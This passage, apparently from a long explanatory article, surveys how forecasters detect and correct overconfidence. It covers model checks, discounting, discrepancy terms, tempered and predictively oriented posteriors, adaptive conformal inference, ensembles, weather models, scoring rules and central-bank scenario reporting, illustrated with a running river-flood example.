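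A prompt that made everyone less confident would make people who were already calibrated underconfident. Walters and colleagues tested for this in another experiment with 250 people and randomly chosen questions on nine topics. On the four topics where people were normally overconfident, listing unknowns reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. It had no significant effect on the other five, where people were calibrated or slightly underconfident. A good correction should work this way, but the evidence that the effect differed between the two groups of topics was only marginal (p = 0.063).

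The experiments measured confidence in a choice between listed answers, not the width of an interval. Walters and colleagues suggest that the prompt might also widen intervals, but they did not test this. They also point out that the prompt works only for unknowns that people can recognise. The hydrologist could write "I don't know whether the gates will open" only because she knows there is a reservoir upstream.

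Changing how people state their forecasts can also help. Haran developed a method in which people divide the whole range of possible values into intervals and give a probability for each one, including values they might otherwise have ignored. This reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. Long practice with quick, clear feedback also works, according to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, but such feedback is rare outside fields like weather forecasting. Someone who forecasts the economy ten years ahead may receive it only a few times in a career.

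The best forecasters tend to revise their forecasts often and by small amounts. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first figure or to change it rarely and by a lot. Those who made small changes were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, which also left them less to correct. Small revisions are therefore a sign of skill, and copying them would not make a poor forecast accurate. When the operators confirm that the gates are open, the hydrologist should make one large revision.

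### When past errors are a poor guide

Corrections based on a record assume that future errors will resemble past ones. For scientific measurements, the past errors may themselves be larger than the record shows. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influence them. Measurements can agree and all be wrong, as happened with the speed of light, so he treats the heavy tails in his data as a lower bound on the true tails.

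*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes how the US Federal Reserve and several other central banks estimate the uncertainty of new forecasts from past forecast errors. This method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Past errors reflect how forecasters performed with the information they had at the time, whereas a computer simulation of the economy can look more accurate than it is because its designers already know what happened.

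The choice of years can greatly affect the range a forecaster publishes. Suppose a bank's unemployment forecasts miss by one percentage point every year for 20 years, so it publishes a range of plus or minus one point. Then a financial crisis causes a miss of five points. If the bank always bases its range on the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) over the last 20 years, the range widens to about plus or minus 1.5 points. It narrows to plus or minus one point when the crisis year drops out of the record 20 years later, even if another crisis is just as likely as before. The range is therefore too narrow for both the first crisis and the next one.

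The Federal Reserve's policymakers judge whether uncertainty is higher or lower than past forecast errors imply. In October 2007, shortly before a severe recession, a large majority judged growth and unemployment to be more uncertain than the previous 20 years of forecasts implied. They had noticed unusual stress in financial markets, which an average of past errors could not reflect. They continued to report higher uncertainty until March 2013.

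Judgement can therefore respond to a changed condition before that condition produces any forecast errors to measure. Its reliability is harder to establish, because the policymakers made qualitative assessments. They didn't specify how much wider the ranges should have been, so nobody can calculate how often outcomes would have fallen inside them. The Bank of England did publish numerical judgements about whether risks were greater on one side of its forecasts than the other, but a 2012 analysis that the paper cites questioned their accuracy.

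## Which methods make a system widen its own uncertainty?

The Federal Reserve's policymakers could see that financial markets were under stress and judge their forecasts to be less certain. Many forecasting systems, however, run with nobody watching. A program that estimates a river's level every minute, for example, can respond to a failed assumption only by following a rule that someone wrote in advance. The simplest rules raise an alarm and leave the model unchanged, while others change how the model learns or replace its uncertainty intervals.

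### Checks that raise an alarm

In a posterior predictive check, a forecaster fits her model, uses it to simulate many records of the same length as the real one, and counts how many are at least as extreme as the real one. For example, a forecaster might consider only two rates of rain, 60% and 30%, when the true rate is 50%. After 200 days, 100 of them wet, her odds are 630,000 to 1 in favour of 60%. But only about 0.3% of the 200-day records simulated from her fitted model have 100 wet days or fewer. The check reveals this poor fit because it compares the favoured rate with the data, while the odds only compare the two rates with each other.

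The result depends on which statistic the hydrologist compares. In the gauge example, she assumed a constant level, but the river rose by 10 cm between her first 100 readings and her last 100. Her estimate is the average of all 200, so records simulated from her model have the same average as the real one, and comparing averages doesn't reveal the problem. Comparing the spread does, because the real readings have a standard deviation of 5.1 cm and the simulated ones about 1 cm.

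Fitting pulls a model towards the data, so testing it on the same data makes it look better than it is. The failed check on the average is an extreme case of this. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as conservative, meaning that they detect problems too rarely. One remedy is to test the model on data held back from the fit. If the hydrologist had fitted her model to the first 100 readings and tested it on the rest, the averages of the two sets would have differed by 10 cm, whereas her model implied a standard deviation of 0.14 cm for that difference.

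Engineers can check a Kalman filter as it runs, because the filter already calculates the expected standard deviation of the gap between each reading and its prediction. They can divide each gap by that standard deviation, square the result, and add up the squares over, say, ten readings. If the model is right, the total averages 10 and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. For the first ten readings after the gate opened, the total would be roughly 900.

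Even a good check produces false alarms. Running this one every ten minutes with the 5% threshold would produce about seven a day, and the operators would soon ignore them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but delay the detection of a slow change. An alarm also doesn't show which assumption failed or how wide the forecast should now be.

### Forgetting old data

The hydrologist's estimate got stuck because each new reading counted for less than the one before. She can prevent this by giving every new reading a fixed weight, such as 0.1, and the old estimate the other 0.9. On average, each reading then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so an error of 10 cm falls to about 1.2 cm (10 × 0.9²⁰) after 20 readings.

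The drawback of a fixed weight is that the estimate stays noisy. If each reading has an error of standard deviation s and the weight is g, the estimate's standard deviation settles at s√(g / (2 − g)) and falls no further, even if the river stays level for a year. With s = 1 cm and g = 0.1, this is 0.23 cm, the same as for a plain average of 19 readings.

| Weight of each new reading | Error left 20 readings after a 10 cm jump | Standard deviation while the river is steady |
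|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.2 cm | 0.07 cm |
| 0.1 | 1.2 cm | 0.23 cm |
| 0.3 | 0.008 cm | 0.42 cm |

Discounting keeps the stated uncertainty above a minimum, but does not widen it when the level jumps. With a weight of 0.1, the stated standard deviation is 0.23 cm both before and after the gate opens, so the 95% interval misses the true level for about 30 readings, compared with about 260,000 for the plain average.

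An adaptive filter can square the gap between each reading and its prediction, and add any excess over the expected value to the variance of its estimate. A gap of 10 cm has a square of 100, compared with an expected value of about 1, so the filter adds about 99. The weight of the new reading rises to 99%, and the estimate moves almost all the way to the new level in one step, with a stated standard deviation of about 1 cm. A single false reading, caused by a floating branch hitting the sensor, would move the estimate just as far. Waiting for several large gaps in a row avoids this mistake but delays the response to a real change.

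### Widening on an outside warning

A filter that learns from its gaps has to make a bad prediction first. Some systems can widen earlier by using information from outside the model. Glocker and Kaniovski (2025), in *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals*, do this for forecasts of Austrian economic growth. Since 1996 the Austrian Institute of Economic Research has asked firms how hard it is to predict their own business situation. Glocker and Kaniovski compared an index of the answers with the squared errors of the institute's forecasts from 1996 to 2019. In their simplest model,

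forecast variance = usual variance + 0.048 × (index − its average).

For a September forecast of the current year's growth, each one-point rise in the index adds about 0.08 percentage points to the full width of the one-standard-deviation interval around the forecast. The interval is plus or minus about 0.56 points when the index is at its average of 44.3, and plus or minus about 0.71 points when the index is at 48.2, a level it exceeded a quarter of the time.

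The formula can give a negative variance, which is impossible, when firms are unusually confident. For the September forecast this happens whenever the index is below about 38, and the index has been as low as 24.8. Glocker and Kaniovski also fit a version that can't go negative, but the survey has much less effect on the width in it. They excluded the Covid years from the estimates because the errors were so large, so the formula reflects the link between the survey and forecast errors in more ordinary times.

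### Adding a term for the model's own error

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating a model's error as one more unknown to estimate:

observation = model's prediction + discrepancy + noise.

The discrepancy between the model's output and reality can vary with the model's inputs, such as rainfall. The forecaster gives it a prior distribution, usually centred on zero, with a spread that reflects how wrong she thinks the model could be. She also assumes that similar inputs produce similar discrepancies. If her river model has predicted peaks 20 cm too low after several storms with 50 mm of rain, she raises her forecast for the next such storm by nearly 20 cm.

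For a storm unlike any in the record, past errors provide little information about the discrepancy, so the discrepancy keeps its prior standard deviation. If that is 0.4 m and the other errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the forecast's standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m.

A discrepancy term also stops a long record from producing false certainty. Suppose the river gauge may have a constant offset, with a prior standard deviation of 5 cm. After 100 readings, the random errors contribute only 0.1 cm, but the standard deviation of the river's level is still 5 cm. More readings would not reduce it, because they all contain the same offset. The hydrologist would need a separate measurement, perhaps from a surveyor. These models are hard to use because the readings determine only the sum of the level and the offset, so how she divides it between them depends on her priors.

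White, Bandy and Portone (2025) argue in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* that existing discrepancy models are inadequate when a forecast covers conditions very different from those in the data. A correction learned from storms with the gates shut, for example, contains no information about a release. White and colleagues instead put uncertain terms inside the physical equations. In a model of a pollutant moving through groundwater, they add a term of unknown strength for how uneven ground spreads the pollutant. The rest of the physics still applies under new conditions, but the forecaster has to know roughly what kind of process her model leaves out.

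### Giving the data less weight

Tempering leaves the model as it is and makes the data count for less. Before multiplying by the prior, the forecaster raises the likelihood (the probability of the data under each parameter value) to a power w, which gives a tempered posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

A weight below 1 gives a wider posterior. With w = 0.5, for instance, 200 readings count for as much as 100.

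In the rain example, a weight of 0.1 makes the odds after 200 days about 4 to 1 instead of 630,000 to 1. But after 2,000 days, half of them wet, the odds reach 630,000 to 1 anyway. Tempering with a fixed weight delays false certainty without preventing it. White and colleagues make the same criticism of a broader family of methods that replace the likelihood with another measure of fit.

Jewson reviews several ways to choose the weight. One is to set it so that intervals have the right coverage over repeated samples. This can work well for a single parameter, but Jewson notes that one weight can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter. For the model that assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the true one was 3, a weight of 1/9 makes the 95% intervals for the mean three times as wide and raises their coverage from 49% to 95%. But if the model also had a parameter whose intervals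 were already right, the same weight would make them three times as wide as they should be.

### Scoring the averaged forecast

A method from 2025 changes what the forecaster optimises. Bayesian updating is equivalent to weighting the parameter values to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the weighted average of the values' total logarithmic scores over all the data, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weights from the prior. As data accumulate, the first term comes to dominate, and it is smallest when all the weight is on the value with the best total score.

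McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, keep the second term but change the first to the score of the averaged forecast. If p(yᵢ | θ) is the probability that parameter value θ gives to observation yᵢ, and E is an average over the weights, the two versions of the first term are

ordinary Bayes: −Σ E[log p(yᵢ | θ)]

predictively oriented: −Σ log E[p(yᵢ | θ)].

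The only difference is whether the averaging comes before or after the logarithm. The rain example shows how much this matters. When half of all days are wet, the scores per day are as follows, and lower is better:

| Weight on the 60% rate | Weight on the 30% rate | Average of the two scores | Score of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 67% | 33% | 0.736 | 0.693 |
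| 50% | 50% | 0.747 | 0.698 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.780 | 0.780 |

Ordinary updating ends with all the weight on 60%, because that gives the best average of the scores. Stacking uses the weights that give the averaged forecast its best score, which are two-thirds on 60% and one-third on 30%. More data don't change this split. If the true rate were 60%, stacking would also put all the weight on 60%.

Predictively oriented posteriors extend stacking to a continuous range of parameter values and add a prior. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, their method forecasts about as well as ordinary Bayes when the model is right, and better when a mixture of parameter values fits the data better than any single value. The forecasts are guaranteed to become calibrated only if some mixture of the model's forecasts matches the true distribution.

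McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. They used each object's brightness at several wavelengths to predict its redshift, a measure of how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth. Most of the redshifts were low, but a few were very high. At stated levels above 90%, ordinary Bayesian intervals contained the actual redshift less often than they should have, while the new method's coverage was much closer to the stated level.

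Another test used 5,988 putts by professional golfers and a standard curve relating success to distance. The ordinary posterior concentrated around one value for the effect of distance, while the new posterior had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues take this as a sign that there may be two groups of golfers. But the model uses only the distance and result of each putt, not who made it. A single curve with a different shape could fit those data just as well, so the two peaks are better evidence that the curve is wrong than that there are two groups.

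White and colleagues tried the approach on models closer to those engineers use. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to 40 noisy points from a curve and then made the curve bend more. As the fit got worse, the predictively oriented intervals widened, while the ordinary ones hardly changed. In the groundwater example, they left the spreading process out of the model. The predictively oriented intervals covered the measurements, and the method's parameter estimates were less biased.

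The experiments also showed two drawbacks. With only 40 points, the new intervals were wider than the ordinary ones even when the line was nearly right, so the new method agrees with ordinary Bayes in that case only when there is a lot of data. The calculation is also much harder. With 100 random samples, the estimate of the new method's first term could be wrong by about 600%, compared with at most 20% for ordinary Bayes, and it took 10,000 samples to settle. Drawing that many is impractical when each sample requires a slow simulation.

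Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two posteriors to check the model. If the model is right, both should give nearly the same forecasts, so a large difference suggests that it is wrong. They tried this on a simulated survey that used 256 travel times between 16 sensors to map how fast seismic waves move underground. When the model had the right sensor positions, the two maps were almost identical. When it had the wrong positions, they differed clearly, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. In the middle of the map, though, the ordinary posterior was wider, so a wrong model doesn't make ordinary Bayes too narrow everywhere.

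Computing both posteriors took only about twice as much computation as the ordinary one alone. But a formal test would have required repeating the calculation for many simulated data sets, which was too slow, so Liu and colleagues compared the maps by eye. In smaller simulations where the formal test was practical, it was less able to detect faults when the model had many parameters.

The theory behind predictively oriented posteriors assumes independent data, which is a problem when conditions change over time. For the 200 gauge readings, the method would put about half its weight near the old river level and half near the new one. This describes the whole record well, and much better than an estimate halfway between the levels. But the river is now at the new level, so the hydrologist would do better to discount the old readings.

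### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Conformal methods work with any model because they build intervals from its past errors. To make a 90% interval, the forecaster finds the error size that 90% of past errors stayed below and extends the interval that far on either side of the new forecast. If the past and new errors are exchangeable (equally likely to come in any order), then with a small correction for the number of past errors, the interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome, even if the model is poor.

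Errors are not exchangeable when a reservoir gate has just opened. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to deal with such changes. As *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes, the method uses the errors so far as its record and a working miss rate to set the width. With a target miss rate of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, it works as follows:

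1. Set the working miss rate to 0.10.
2. Find the error size that a share of past errors equal to 1 minus the working rate stayed below, and use it to make the next interval.
3. When the outcome arrives, add 0.05 × (0.10 − miss) to the working rate, where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside.
4. Add the new error to the record and return to step 2.

One miss lowers the working rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval has to be wide enough to cover 94.5% of past errors. Each hit raises the rate by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. A second miss in a row would lower the rate to 0.01, and a third to −0.035. The interval includes every possible value while the rate is negative, which would last for the next seven forecasts.

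These unlimited intervals make the guarantee possible. After T forecasts with M misses, the working rate is

0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 × T − M).

An interval of unlimited width can't miss, so the rate can't fall below −0.045. The first 100 forecasts can therefore include at most 12 misses. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, and the share of misses approaches 10% as the forecasts continue.

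A smaller step gives steadier intervals, but the guarantee takes longer to tighten. *SPLICE* (2026), which applies the method to filling gaps in hourly records, calculates that at its settings the bound on the error in the miss rate falls below 0.01 only after 9,980 steps. For a 91-day gap, or 2,184 hours, the bound is 0.046, though actual coverage was much closer to the target than the bound requires. *SPLICE* also keeps the working rate between fixed limits above 0 and below 1. If this keeps the widest interval finite, the guarantee no longer holds in every case, because every outcome could fall outside that interval.

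A larger step can widen the interval too much. With a step of 0.2, a single miss would make the next interval unlimited, which would take 12 misses in a row with a step of 0.01. The best step size depends on how quickly conditions change, which the forecaster may not know, so later versions adjust the step as they go. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) finds that most existing methods still adapt slowly, measured by how long coverage takes to return to its target after a change.

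*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the whole series. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) says that a method gives up the guarantee for each individual step in order to adapt. A forecaster who knows nothing could meet a 90% long-run guarantee by giving an unlimited interval nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth.

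Average coverage can also hide the misses that matter most. Suppose a river floods on 20 days out of 1,000. A system could miss all 20 flood days and 80 ordinary days and still have 90% coverage. The system widens its intervals only after a miss, which is too late if the first miss is a flood that goes over the flood wall.

### Networks that disagree

An ensemble of neural networks can widen its forecast before it makes an error. The forecaster trains several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and averages their forecasts. Their forecasts tend to be similar on cases like those in the training data but may differ on unfamiliar ones, which widens the combined forecast by adding between-model variance.

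Suppose five networks each forecast a river's peak with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. For an ordinary storm, their central forecasts are 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 m, and the combined standard deviation is 0.31 m. For a storm twice as heavy as any in the training data, the forecasts are 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.9 and 6.2 m, and this wider spread raises the combined standard deviation to 0.66 m without anyone having to flag the storm as unusual.

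In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles with several other methods on images, text and online advertising data. They tested the methods under distribution shift, in which a model is used in different conditions from those it was fitted in, for example by corrupting images more and more severely. Every method's probabilities became less reliable as the shift grew. Ensembles generally remained the most reliable, and about five networks were often enough. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. The networks were small by current standards, so the ranking may not apply to today's largest models.

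Ensembles fail when their members share a blind spot. If all five river networks learned from storms with the gates shut and have no information about the gates, each will make the same forecast whether the gates are open or shut. Their agreement then reflects their shared training data, and the combined forecast stays narrow even when the gates are open.

The original flood forecast, which gave a 0.04% chance of water overtopping the wall, is a hard case for most of these methods because the hydrologist's record contained no misfit, no unusual run of misses and no unfamiliar rainfall. An outside indicator, such as the water level in the reservoir, could have helped, as could a discrepancy term with a prior wide enough to allow for a release. To use either, she would have had to suspect that something outside her record could matter.

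| Method | What triggers widening | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive check | Nothing directly; a mismatch with simulated data raises an alarm | A known false-alarm rate, if properly calibrated | The chosen comparison misses the fault |
| Check on a filter's errors | Nothing directly; gaps larger than expected raise an alarm | A known false-alarm rate, if the filter's assumptions hold | Too many false alarms, or slow detection |
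| Discounting old data | Nothing; the spread has a fixed floor | Old data lose influence at a known rate | Extra noise, and misses just after a jump |
| Outside indicator | A rise in the indicator | Nothing | The link between the indicator and the errors changes |
| Discrepancy term | Inputs unlike those in the record | Correct uncertainty only if its prior is sound | It can't learn about conditions missing from the data |
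| Tempered posterior | A weight below 1 | Correct coverage for one parameter, if the weight is right | It still becomes falsely certain with enough data |
| Predictively oriented posterior | Data that no single parameter value explains | Calibration in large samples, if some mixture matches the truth | Changes over time, and heavy computation |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A miss | Long-run coverage | The first misses, and rare cases that matter most |
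| Neural-network ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Nothing | The networks share a blind spot |

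## When is a wide forecast better than a smooth, confident one?

A forecaster who sees several possible futures can average them into a single value or map instead of reporting how far apart they are. The smooth forecast that results looks precise and can have the smallest average error, even if what it describes will never happen.

### Why averaging gives smooth forecasts

Suppose a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on one of two towns and miss the other. It is equally likely to pass north or south, so each town has an even chance of getting 40 mm or nothing. If a forecaster predicts an amount a for a town whose actual rainfall is X, her expected squared error is

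E[(X − a)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − a)².

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she forecasts the mean, 20 mm. The map with the least squared error therefore shows 20 mm in both towns, which is certain to be wrong. If the drains in each town overflow at 30 mm, the map shows no flood, although one town will definitely flood.

A map that puts the whole storm over one town, chosen at random, looks like a real day but scores worse than the smooth map. It is exactly right half the time, but otherwise it is wrong by 40 mm in both towns, because it predicts rain in the dry town and none in the wet one. Its average squared error is 800 per town, compared with 400 for the smooth map.

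The same thing happened in machine-learned weather models, which learn from decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere, then predict further ahead from their own output. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was trained to minimise squared error. Its developers acknowledged that this encouraged it to blur its forecasts where it was uncertain. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the targets they tested, but a blurred forecast gains some of its accuracy by avoiding the double penalty.

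### Forecasts made of many realistic days

A generative ensemble produces many forecasts, each of which should look like weather that could happen. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) introduced one that makes a 15-day global forecast in 8 minutes. It starts each 12-hour step from random noise and removes the noise in stages, guided by the two previous states of the atmosphere, until a plausible next state remains. Different noise produces a different forecast. In the storm example, about half the forecasts would put the rain in the north and half in the south.

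Forecasters usually score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule. For an outcome y it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecasts to the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better, and for a single-valued forecast the CRPS is just the size of the error.

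| Forecast for the two towns | Average squared error | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in both | 400 | 20 mm |
| 40 mm in one, chosen at random | 800 | 20 mm |
| Ensemble, half with the storm in each town | 400 (for its mean) | 10 mm |

The ensemble's mean is as smooth as the first map, so it has the same squared error. But the ensemble scores better on the CRPS because it shows that each town will get either 40 mm or nothing.

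GenCast was more skilful than ENS, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Newer systems have reached similar accuracy in different ways. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports a lead over ENS almost identical to GenCast's, and *U-Cast* (2026) reports an average CRPS 0.21% better than GenCast's. The model in *Sonny-ENS* (2026) improved on ENS by an average of 8.3% in tests on 2022 weather and came within 2.8% of GenCast, which took more than 100 times as much computation to train. FGN, GenCast's successor, introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), had a CRPS 6.3% lower than Sonny-ENS's.

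Some of these results may be better than the models would achieve in daily use, because researchers often start the models from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that is not available in real time. When Sonny-ENS started from an operational analysis instead, its CRPS for the first day rose by 8.8–13.9%, but the difference fell below 1.5% after day 10.

Accuracy alone does not show whether the spread is right. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) describes the usual check, which divides the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its mean. In a perfect ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one more member, so the ratio should be 1, as in the storm example, where both figures are 20 mm. FourCastNet 3's ratio was close to 1, though its ensemble was slightly too wide for the first 24 hours and then too narrow for a while. U-Cast's ensemble was slightly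 too narrow at short and medium range. A variant of U-Cast had a better spread but a worse CRPS, so the model with the best CRPS may not have the best spread.

Like coverage, these ratios are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. An ensemble can also pass both tests with impossible maps. *FourCastNet 3* points out that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble separately at each location would leave its CRPS unchanged. In the storm example, a quarter of the shuffled maps would show 40 mm in both towns and another quarter would show no rain. Each town would still have the right 50% chance, but a county with enough pumps for one town would wrongly conclude it had a 25% chance of needing twice as many.

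### What width costs

A wide forecast scores worse than a narrow one whenever the outcome is close to what both expected. Take the hydrologist's original river forecast, which was normal with a mean of 4.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and compare it with one that doubles the standard deviation to 0.6 m. If the river peaks d metres from 4.0 m, the wide forecast's logarithmic score minus the narrow one's is

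log 2 − 4.17d².

Lower scores are better. The wide forecast scores 0.53 worse than the confident one if the river peaks at 4.2 m and 3.47 better if it peaks at 5.0 m. If these were the only two outcomes, the wide forecast would score better on average when the river peaked at 5.0 m more than about 13% of the time.

The wide forecast can score at most log 2, or 0.69, worse than the narrow one, but there is no limit to how much better it can score. Under this score, being too narrow is therefore worse than being too wide. If the true standard deviation is 0.3 m, stating 0.6 m worsens the average score by 0.32, whereas stating 0.3 m when the true value is 0.6 m worsens it by 0.81.

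That asymmetry depends on the score. The CRPS penalizes both mistakes equally, by about 2.7 cm. Erring on the wide side is therefore safer only if the forecast's users would suffer especially badly from an outcome it had given almost no probability.

The hydrologist can widen her forecast more easily by using her mixture forecast, which allows for a 20% chance that the operators release water from the reservoir.

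| Forecast | Change in score at 4.2 m | Change in score at 5.0 m | Share of 5.0 m outcomes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation doubled | Loses 0.53 | Gains 3.47 | 13% |
| Mixture | Loses 0.12 | Gains 2.82 | 4% |

The mixture gives every outcome at least 80% of the probability density it had before, so it can't lose more than −log 0.8, or 0.22. It is a good choice if she knows which assumption might fail and in which direction. But if the river peaked at 3.2 m for a reason she hadn't considered, doubling the standard deviation would gain 1.97 and the mixture only 0.41.

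### The case for a narrow forecast

A forecast that is too wide can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the town closes its riverside road whenever the chance of water overtopping the 5.0 m flood wall is above 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, it closes the road when the forecast peak is above 4.3 m, but with 0.6 m, that threshold drops to 3.6 m. If 0.3 m was right, a town using 0.6 m will close the road for many harmless storms, and residents may learn to ignore the warnings.

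A wide range can also protect the forecaster instead of the user. Someone who predicts inflation of 2–20% will almost certainly be right, but has said very little. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one of its studies, people compared two estimates, 140–150 and 50–300, of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Although they knew the correct answer was 159, 90% preferred the narrow range, which missed it.

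Their preference for the narrow range makes sense, because it was off by only nine countries and the wide one was almost useless. But being off by nine countries had no consequences. If a river forecast were too low by the same proportion, the water could go over the flood wall, so the result doesn't show that people would want a narrow range when a near miss could do serious harm.

Forecasters have an incentive to satisfy this preference anyway. Yaniv and Foster (1997) note in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that listeners can reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but can't judge its accuracy until later. In one experiment, 43 people gave 95% ranges for 42 quantities, but the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. They were no wider than the ranges of people who had stated a best guess and a likely error.

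Stretching these ranges would not have made them useful. The median person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. Someone who put the height of Everest between 25,000 and 30,000 feet would have had to say between −15,000 and 70,000 feet. The multiplier has to be this large to cover a person's few worst answers, but it makes the ranges for all their better answers uninformative. The original ranges did contain some information about uncertainty, since people tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger (the correlation averaged 0.76).

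People who know very little may be unable to give a range that is both informative and likely to be right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between being informative and being right. An organisation that requires a range from every forecaster may therefore be creating some of the overconfidence in its forecasts.

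### Faithful and complete reports

Parker and Risbey argue for a different standard in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*. An uncertainty report, they say, should be faithful, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes, and complete, meaning it covers every significant source of uncertainty and all the available evidence. A hydrologist's report is unfaithful if she believes her 0.3 m but publishes 0.6 m to avoid blame, and incomplete if she publishes 0.3 m without mentioning the gates.

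Parker and Risbey's standard rules out forecasts that are needlessly wide as well as those that are falsely confident. They warn that an underconfident report can delay action because readers think too little is known. They also worry that if people discover that experts have overstated their precision, they will trust those experts less, even on questions where the evidence is strong.

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, a faithful report has to give a range, like the hydrologist's 2.7–7.2% chance of overtopping. Parker and Risbey criticise the UK's 2009 climate projections for including precise probabilities for rainfall on London's wettest summer day in the 2080s. They think scientists did not understand the climate well enough to justify that precision.

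Completeness is harder to achieve because a complete forecast includes the risk of surprise. One method for combining climate models gives zero probability to any amount of change that no model predicts. In *Minimizing Model ‘Misuse’*, Smith warns against treating the diversity of models as the uncertainty of the future, and suggests stating a separate probability of a "big surprise". The hydrologist could publish her original 95% interval of 3.41 m to 4.59 m for the usual case and add that, allowing for a release, there is about a 15% chance that the peak will fall outside it.

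She had a specific failure in mind when she calculated the 15%. For failures nobody has thought of, Parker and Risbey list five conditions that make a surprise more likely:

- the system is complex
- the forecaster knows little about it
- she is overconfident about what she knows
- it has surprised people before
- it now faces new conditions.

They consider the risk negligible when someone takes an aspirin for a familiar headache, but not when scientists project the climate decades ahead. They also suggest that a forecaster test any range by imagining that the outcome was 10% above her upper limit and trying to explain how it happened. If she can easily find a reasonable explanation, the range is too narrow.

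These five conditions don't determine how much wider a forecast should be. Two careful experts could agree that all five apply and still widen their forecasts by very different amounts. Parker and Risbey ask experts to explain how they reached their ranges, which at least lets others challenge the reasoning. They also ask the people who commission forecasts to say which probabilities would change their decisions. If the town acts only on risks above 1%, the hydrologist can concentrate on outcomes whose probability might be either above or below that threshold.

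### Fan charts and scenarios

Central banks have tried both wide bands and separate scenarios. From the 1990s the Bank of England published fan charts, which show the most likely path of inflation surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future. In 2023 it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations.

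Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England abolish its fan charts. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes him as saying they have "weak conceptual foundations" and "receive little attention from the public". He wanted the Bank to emphasize its central forecast less and regularly publish alternative scenarios. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform after Bernanke* reports the review's argument that alternative scenarios would help explain the risks to the forecast and the reasons for policy.

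A fan chart shows how likely different inflation rates are, but not what would cause them. It also shows each date separately, so a reader can't tell whether high inflation next year would lead to high inflation the year after. A wider fan would not restore these links between dates, which shuffling also removes from a weather ensemble. If there are two distinct possibilities, a fan with a single peak may be darkest between them, like the smooth map that puts 20 mm in both towns.

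Scenarios keep each possible future intact, but on their own they don't show how likely it is. The Bank relied on them completely in April 2026, after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. It published no central forecast. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month set out three scenarios instead:

| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and prices | Inflation |
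|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow the path implied by futures markets | None | Peaks a little above 3.5%, ends a little below 2% |
| B | Peak at a similar level but stay higher | Modest | Peaks a little above 3.5%, ends close to 2% |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Peaks above 6%, ends around 2.5% |

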